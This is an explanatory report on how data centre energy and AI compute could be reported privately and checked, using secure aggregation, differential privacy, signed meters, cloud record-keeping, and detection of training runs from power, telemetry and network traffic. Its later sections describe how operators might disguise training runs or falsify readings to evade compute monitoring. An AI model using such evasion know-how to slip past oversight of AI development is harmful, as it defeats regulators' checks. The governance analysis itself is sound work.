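The first published results covered 112,000 employees, 11% of the Greater Boston workforce, according to the City of Boston's *First-of-its-kind report on Greater Boston gender wage gap released*. Women earned 23 cents less per dollar than men. In 2019 the Boston Women's Workforce Council found a gap of 30 cents but refused to compare it with its 2017 result. Its *2019 Report Highlights* (2019) explains that the process hid who had contributed, so the council could not know whether the datasets were comparable.

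Later reports do make such comparisons. *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (Wojtanik, 2023) gives the gap in base pay as 21 cents in 2023, when the data covered 17% of the workforce. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) gives it as 12 cents in 2025, the lowest on record. But coverage had dropped to 11%, and the gap shrank partly because men's pay had fallen. Men's average performance pay was down 40% in two years, and the researchers said they could not tell from their data why men's wages had declined. Perhaps some employers that pay large bonuses, such as investment firms, took part in 2023 but not in 2025. If so, the gap could have narrowed without any employer changing what it paid.

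An average PUE would have the same problem if different data centres contributed each year. To avoid this, each operator could enter both years' figures in the same session. In the German example, sites A and B would each enter 16 GWh of total energy and 10 GWh of IT energy for each year. The servers would add up each column, giving a combined PUE of 1.6 in both years. The new site, C, has no figures for the first year, so the form would leave it out. An evaluator could get separate sums for regulated and unregulated sites in the same way, and use them to estimate the effect of a PUE limit without names or even pseudonyms. Closed sites would still be missing, and the evaluator would have to choose the groups in advance.

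The evaluator would also want to know how much of the industry took part. For its first report, the council compared its sample with employers' federal filings from the same zip codes. A data centre scheme could compare its energy total with a figure from grid meters, such as the one Ireland publishes.

### Adding noise to the total

Secure computation doesn't stop readers from working out a large site's figure from an exact total. Differential privacy limits this by adding measured random noise, so that the published result barely depends on any one contributor. The most common way to add it is the Laplace mechanism. It draws the noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with

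noise scale = largest possible contribution ÷ privacy parameter

The noise scale is also the average size of the error. A smaller privacy parameter gives more protection and more noise.

Suppose 20 sites use 1,000 MW in total, no site can count for more than 500 MW, and the privacy parameter is 1. The noise scale is then 500 MW, so the typical error is half the true total. The published figure could easily be 600 or 1,400 MW, and it has a 37% chance of being off by more than 500 MW.

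In return, every site gets a precise guarantee. The probability of drawing noise of a given size, positive or negative, is proportional to e^(−size ÷ noise scale). Removing a 500 MW site shifts the total by 500 MW, which changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^(500 ÷ 500), or about 2.7, so someone who sees the result can't be sure that the site was in the data. With a parameter of 10, the noise scale would shrink to 50 MW, but the factor could be as high as 22,000, which gives hardly any protection.

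A lower cap also reduces the noise. If each site can count for at most 50 MW, the noise scale falls to 50 MW, but the calculation has to treat any larger site as if it used 50. Whether this works depends on how equal the sites are:

| Sites | Total before noise, 500 MW cap | Total before noise, 50 MW cap |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty of 50 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| One of 430 MW and nineteen of 30 MW | 1,000 MW | 620 MW |
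| Typical noise in both cases | 500 MW | 50 MW |

The lower cap gives a total typically within 5% of the truth when sites are equal in size, but with one giant site it cuts 380 MW from the total before any noise is added. Many national data centre markets look more like the second case.

The noise doesn't grow with the number of sites, so the method works much better for large groups. If 2,000 sites used 100,000 MW between them, noise of 500 MW would be an error of 0.5%. An EU-wide total could therefore be useful even though a total for Ireland alone would be too noisy.

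Since 2025, Massachusetts has combined secure computation and differential privacy to publish statistics on who works for its larger employers. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) covers about 760,000 private-sector employees, and each published count has a 95% chance of being within 45 people of the count in the data. The noise can be this small because one employee changes a count by only one. It would not hide an employer with 5,000 staff from someone who already knew all the other employers' numbers. Protecting a data centre is much harder because the noise has to hide the whole site.

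Noise also makes it harder to measure change. If a country published its total every year with a noise scale of 50 MW, the change between two years would contain noise from both and have a typical error of 75 MW. A policy that cut a total of 1,000 MW by 3% would save 30 MW, which is too little to distinguish from the noise. Each release also weakens the protection, so five yearly totals with a parameter of 1 can together reveal as much as one total with a parameter of 5.

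The servers can generate the noise as part of the secure computation, so nobody sees the exact total. If the 20 sites don't trust the servers to do this, each can add noise to its own figure before submitting it, but the typical error in the total will be more than four times as large.

### Showing that a figure is genuine

Secret sharing keeps each operator's figure private but doesn't check that it is true, so it wouldn't detect an operator entering 40 MW instead of 50. The Boston system relied on employers to enter valid data. That was reasonable for volunteers, who had little to gain from lying, but a data centre operator facing a PUE limit or a carbon tax has more reason to cheat.

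Hussain, McDaniel and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Sustainability in Data Centers*, set out how operators might prove their energy and carbon figures without exposing them. The article is a research agenda for a system they had not built. They assume that almost anyone involved might cheat, including operators avoiding a tax, tenants, customers' software, hackers and even inspectors under political pressure. They cite Volkswagen, which installed software in about 11 million cars to mislead regulators during emissions tests.

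One defence is a meter that uses a secret key stored inside it to digitally sign each reading, along with the time and its serial number. If the operator changes a reading from 50 MW to 40, the signature no longer matches. But the signature can't show that the meter measured everything. If a site draws 50 MW and the operator runs a cable around the meter to a 10 MW hall, the meter will correctly sign a reading of 40 MW. A meter with rigged software, like the software in Volkswagen's cars, would sign false readings. Someone independent still has to inspect the wiring, test the meter and seal it.

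Trusted hardware can protect the software that collects the readings. Many processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which shields a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement identifying that program. Hussain and colleagues propose running a collector there to record the resources each computing job uses. A second program would turn those records into proofs that regulators and customers could check. The researchers warn that current protected areas may not have enough access to monitor jobs running elsewhere on the machine, and that an attacker could exploit flaws in the collector. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof hardware among the unsolved problems.

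The same hardware could replace the three separate servers and add up figures from several operators. Hussain and colleagues suggest using Google's Confidential Space, a service that lets only approved programs read the encrypted data. Operators, some of which compete with Google, would then have to trust the hardware and Google's service.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about a number without revealing the number. Suppose a site uses 12 GWh in total and 10 GWh for IT, and the law limits PUE to 1.3. The operator can prove that its signed total reading is no more than 1.3 times its signed IT reading. The inspector learns that this named site complies, but not how much energy it uses or its exact PUE. This proof is relatively simple because it involves only two readings, whereas a proof about an AI training run would have to cover a vast computation.

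Such proofs could also keep bad entries out of a secret-sharing total. If operator B has a 60 MW grid connection, the servers could require proof that its hidden figure lies between 0 and 60. That would block the 50,000 entered in the wrong unit and the deliberate 350, but not a false 40. To block that too, the servers would have to require proof that B's shares add up to a reading signed by its meter. The total would then be as trustworthy as the meters and their installation.

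### Compared with a trusted statistics office

A statistics office that sees each site's figures, as Ireland's does under a strict confidentiality law, can do most of this more simply. Its staff can question unusual readings, follow a site from year to year, and go back to the data to answer new questions.

In the EU's first reporting round, average installed IT power was so far above the median that some operators had probably used the wrong unit. If the operators had used secret sharing only to add up their figures, the study team would have had the average but could not have seen what was wrong with it. Servers can also calculate a median from shares, but someone has to request it before the session begins.

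The Massachusetts programme shows how hard it is to clean data that nobody sees. A 2024 law requires employers with more than 100 staff to file workforce forms with the state. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 32* (2024) requires the state secretary to pass the private employers' forms to the labour office, so the state holds the individual filings anyway. The researchers encrypt the data only for the analysis, after extracting it from typed and handwritten forms. In 2026 they received 2,294 private-sector submissions and used 1,526, leaving out unreadable forms and employers outside Massachusetts. Their software could misread numbers, so they checked any discrepancy of more than 20 people by hand.

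At that stage, the team protected the data by using a room with controlled access and computers that were never connected to the internet. A statistics office could provide the same protection. The labour office's *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs* add that individual filings are not public records. The report avoids comparing years because the team did not track which organisations had filed in earlier years. Encryption did not prevent this tracking, since the state received the forms under employers' names.

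If operators are willing to give their figures to a statistics office, secure computation is of little extra use for calculating a national total. It is even less useful in the EU, where ministries need each site's figures for enforcement. It is more useful where no acceptable office exists, or where nobody wants the liability of holding the data, as in Boston.

The same method could work in colocation buildings, where EU rules allow tenants to report anonymously to their landlord. The landlord could take the university's role, and an outside accountant could take the council's. The landlord would learn the building's total storage but not any tenant's share of it, provided there were enough tenants and the accountant didn't collude. The form could reject entries that were too large for a tenant's rented space, which would catch many unit errors before encryption.

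Operators could also use the method to compare themselves with one another. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe how each Boston employer privately receives a ranking of its pay gap among the participants. A data centre operator might want to know whether its PUE is good for a site of its size and climate, without showing the figure to competitors. It would have little reason to lie, because a false PUE would give it a false ranking.

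## Reporting compute use and checking it against power

The reports described so far mostly cover electricity and water. Some governments also want to know how much AI computing a data centre does, because developers have generally needed a great deal of it to train the most capable models. Only the companies that run the chips can measure their computing directly, but a site's electricity use limits how much they can plausibly claim.

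### What a compute report could contain

| Figure | What a regulator could learn from it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of accelerators | The most computing the site could do | Includes idle chips |
| Accelerator-hours | How long customers had the chips | Includes hours in which the chips did little |
| Utilisation | How much of their peak speed the chips reached | Companies calculate it differently |
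| Largest single job | Whether anyone passed a training threshold | A developer can split a job between sites |
| Share used for training | What the computing was for | Depends on what counts as training |

AI researchers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A regulator could estimate a site's total from the report:

FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

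Suppose customers booked 6 million accelerator-hours in a month, on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and reached 35% of that peak. They used 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total. No single job can be larger than the total, so the regulator knows that nobody ran a job of 10^25 FLOP there that month.

Reported compute use depends on how utilisation and peak speed are defined. Monitoring software often gives utilisation as the percentage of time in which a chip was doing anything. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still average 35% of its peak speed, so an operator that reported 95% would overstate its computing nearly threefold. Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. According to *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, NVIDIA's H100 chip can do almost 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, but only about half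 as many with 16-bit numbers.

The EU's server capacity figure is a poor measure of AI computing capacity. Its benchmark, from the EU's 2019 design rules for servers, tests processors, memory and storage but not GPUs. A server with eight GPUs gets roughly the same rating as one with the same processors and no GPUs, although it can do many times as much AI computing. An AI campus could therefore report less server capacity than an older data centre full of ordinary servers.

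### The US rules of 2023 and 2024

The United States briefly had reporting rules for compute itself. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the existence and location of each cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the threshold for clusters as 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

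A cluster would reach the reporting threshold with 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster half that size would take 58 days, and its owner would not have to report it, though the developer would still have to report the training run. Heim and colleagues accepted this gap because they thought the rule would still identify the most important companies.

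In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the order that would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. The reports would have named the companies but been confidential, because the law behind the order restricts the publication of business secrets. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

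### What applies in December 2026

No US federal law appears to require regular reports of compute use. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require operators of AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information.

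The bill counts connected facilities together, so an operator could not avoid it by dividing a campus into 40 MW buildings. An operator whose report was six months late could face a penalty, but the bill doesn't specify an amount. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary. The new bill should produce figures on energy and water but probably not on chips or training runs. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and they may have a better chance because Democrats will control the House.

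Three other proposals deal with the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), a summary of the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July lists audits, incident reports and documents describing each model. It is unclear whether any of the three would require regular reports of compute or energy use.

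California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by passing laws that cover transparency, safety plans and incidents for the most advanced models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers work out for themselves whether they have passed that threshold, and the state would need compute records to check.

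The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also document how much computation the training took and the model's known or estimated energy use. These duties apply to models, not data centres, so the Commission can't compare a developer's figures with the EU database unless it finds out which data centres the developer used for training.

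China does not appear to use a compute threshold. Companies that offer generative AI to the public there must register with the internet regulator, regardless of how much compute they used for training.

### Cloud providers as record keepers

Under all of these rules, regulators have to rely mainly on what developers tell them. Heim and colleagues proposed an independent check by cloud providers, similar to the checks banks run on their customers. A provider would verify the identity of anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model, keep records of their use, and tell the regulator if something didn't match. It could also cut off a customer that broke the rules.

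Providers already have most of the data. They must know which chips a customer had and for how long in order to send a bill, and the customer can hardly falsify those records. They also monitor power use and network traffic to keep their equipment running. The billing records alone are enough to calculate an upper limit on how much computing a customer did. A customer that rented 10,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, could have done at most 5.2 × 10^25 operations. That is about half the threshold in the 2023 order, so the provider would have no reason to look further.

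For the few customers with enough chips, Heim and colleagues suggest this procedure:

1. The provider checks who the customer is and who ultimately owns it.
2. The customer declares what it will use the chips for.
3. The provider compares the declaration with its technical data on the jobs.
4. If they don't match, or the data are unclear, the provider investigates before it reports anything.

The main privacy safeguard is that the provider never reads the customer's code or data. The provider would keep detailed records confidential, and the government would get only combined, anonymised statistics on computing trends unless a regulator had legal grounds to see the records. This method cannot check what data a model was trained on, though trusted hardware might eventually let customers prove it.

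Anonymised statistics can't reveal a developer that splits its work between providers. Suppose a developer needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations and does half of them at each of two cloud companies. Each provider sees 0.75 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. As with duplicate connection requests in Texas, the regulator can link the two halves only if both reports carry the customer's name or the same code. The regulator or another central body would have to issue that code, because codes invented separately by each provider wouldn't match.

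A more basic objection is that several of the biggest AI developers own their data centres or have close ties to a company that does. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to them as well, but a company that checks its own computing is not independent. Other developers would have to let a competitor examine their work. Google, for example, rents out chips and sells its own models, so it might learn that a rival had started a big training run.

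Customers could also move to countries with fewer checks, so Heim and colleagues think the scheme needs international agreement. In early 2024, the Commerce Department planned a broader rule that would make US providers identify all their foreign customers. Critics said it would harm privacy and US competitiveness without stopping cyberattacks. A rule for frontier-scale customers would affect far fewer companies. Its threshold would need regular review, though, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation.

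### Checking a compute report against electricity use

Whoever files the report, a regulator can compare it with the site's electricity. Suppose a site's IT equipment draws 100 MW and consists entirely of AI servers. The cluster in the London trial used about 1.4 kW per accelerator, including its share of the server. At that rate:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 71,000 accelerators

If each has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches 40% of it, then over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site can do:

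71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million = about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The site would pass the EU's threshold after about four days and the one in the revoked US order after about 41. But each number in the calculation is uncertain:

| Assumption | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 30% utilisation | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 1.2 kW per accelerator | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit numbers, with twice the peak | 4.4 × 10^26 |
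| 100% utilisation | 5.6 × 10^26 |

Experts can easily differ on such estimates. Heim and colleagues wrote that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough over the same period at the same utilisation.

The manufacturer's power rating can also overstate how much power a server uses. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server rated at 10.2 kW never drew more than 8.4 kW. If each server has eight GPUs, 100 MW could run about 95,000 GPUs at the measured peak, compared with 78,000 at the rated power. Both figures leave out storage and the wider network.

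The check is most useful for finding chips that an operator has left out. Suppose the operator of the 100 MW site reports only 40,000 accelerators. At 1.4 kW each, they would use 56 MW, and the remaining 44 MW could power another 31,000. But newer chips use more power. NVIDIA's B300 is rated at 1.4 kW for the chip alone, according to Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by about 1.74 to include the rest of the server, the network and other equipment, which gives 2.4 kW for each B300. If the 40,000 chips were B300s, they would use 97 MW and the report would look correct, so a regulator needs to know the type of chip as well as the number.

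Power readings can't show what the computing was for. A model needs roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each word or word fragment if it uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) for each one. The site could therefore use 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model or to generate about 10^15 words or fragments for users, and the meter might show 216 GWh in both cases.

The regulator can compare the two figures only if it knows they come from the same site. A US regulator could not get the electricity figure from the planned national energy survey, because the survey's answers are for statistical use only. It would need its own legal authority to collect meter readings.

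### Telling training from other work

More frequent power readings could show whether chips are training a model or answering users' requests. In a typical training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this step about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering requests produces a less steady rhythm because users send them at irregular times.

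A 15-minute reading averages over hundreds of these steps, so the data that Texas needs for demand cuts would not reveal them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter at the site's power input would need to take at least two readings a second. In their simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

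A day has 288 five-minute periods, so checking each one separately would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training runs. Kimpson and colleagues combined the results from a whole day, which lowered the false alarm rate to about 0.1% for each run. They caught 87% of training runs within a day, even when the runs used the best disguise they tested. Small-scale tests suggested that this disguise would nearly double the computing a developer needed. But they had no readings from a real data centre, and they warn that other jobs with a regular cycle can set off the alarm.

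Tests on real chips have used more detailed measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of the chips' built-in measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. Their software told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, though this fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised jobs.

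Even at 98% accuracy, many of the software's warnings can be wrong when most jobs are not training. In the ordinary test, the software found 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other jobs. If a cloud provider used it to check 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 were training, it would find 49 of the training runs but also flag 29 other jobs, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong. Heim and colleagues had already cautioned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false report could get a customer into trouble.

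The operator's own software also collects these readings, so a dishonest operator could replace them with false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a separate probe around a GPU's power cables. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished between training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They tested only one chip, and an inspector would need access to the building to install such probes.

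| Study | Source of readings | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Site power meter | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of training runs found |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own sensors | Nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on power cables | One GPU | 97% accuracy |

Network traffic is better suited to checking the largest single job. Chips that work on the same training run have to exchange data, so a provider can group the chips that communicate and count the chips in each group. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a commercial platform with thousands of GPUs and identified every training job correctly from one minute of traffic. Customers used that platform for training, though, so the result doesn't show how well the method would separate training from other work.

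The size of each group of chips is a clue to its purpose. Large training runs link thousands of chips, whereas answering requests efficiently takes dozens or at most a few hundred, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors also record random samples of the traffic and check that they match the program the operator declared, but that would expose much more of the operator's business than a chip count.

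The category "training" may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models can now perform better by using more compute when they answer a question, and that training and answering may come to look more alike. Developers also train models by having them attempt millions of tasks and rewarding good results. Much of that work is generating answers, which is also what the chips do when serving users. If one operator counts it as training and another doesn't, their reported training shares aren't comparable, even if both report honestly.

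### Satellites, permits and chip sales

Outsiders can estimate a site's size without any report from its operator. Epoch AI looks for large AI data centres in satellite images and counts the cooling units around the buildings. It estimates how much heat they can remove, then works back to the power of the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

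An estimate based on seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha came to 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly what a permit implied. Permits for backup generators provide another estimate, because operators often install enough generators to power the whole site. To estimate computing from power, Epoch AI uses figures on which company owns which chips, and assumes that companies install chips about three months after they are sold.

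The estimates are good but not exact. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 MW for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 GW for a building far too small for that. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the method doesn't work on them.

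This is accurate enough to expose a large omission but not a small one. If an operator reported 30 MW for a site with cooling for 100 MW, a regulator would have good reason to send an inspector, but a report of 90 MW would be too close to check. Cooling capacity can also overstate power use, because a half-empty building can have all its cooling in place. Satellite images can't show how busy the chips are, and Epoch AI often doesn't know which company uses them.

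Such estimates are particularly useful where a government publishes little. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, China, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The research firm SemiAnalysis does similar work commercially, selling companies a model that relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

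The evidence that helps a regulator check a report can also reveal which site an anonymised report describes, as Germany's waste heat platform can. Suppose a ministry publishes a table of coded sites, and one of them has 300 MW of installed IT power and opened in 2026. If Epoch AI lists only one site of roughly that size and age in the country, a competitor can identify it despite the code. The competitor can then read the site's utilisation, training share and largest job from the table, none of which satellite images would have shown.

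Rounding the figures would not keep the biggest sites anonymous, because there are so few of them. In September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. A regulator would do better to check each report under the operator's name, using permits and images, and then publish only totals for groups of sites.

A regulator can check anonymous reports against chip sales without knowing who filed them. If it estimates from sales figures that 500,000 accelerators have reached a country, and operators' reports add up to 350,000, about 30% are missing from the reports. Some may still be in warehouses or have gone abroad, and others may be in sites too small to report. To find out which operators had left chips out, the regulator would have to know who filed each report.
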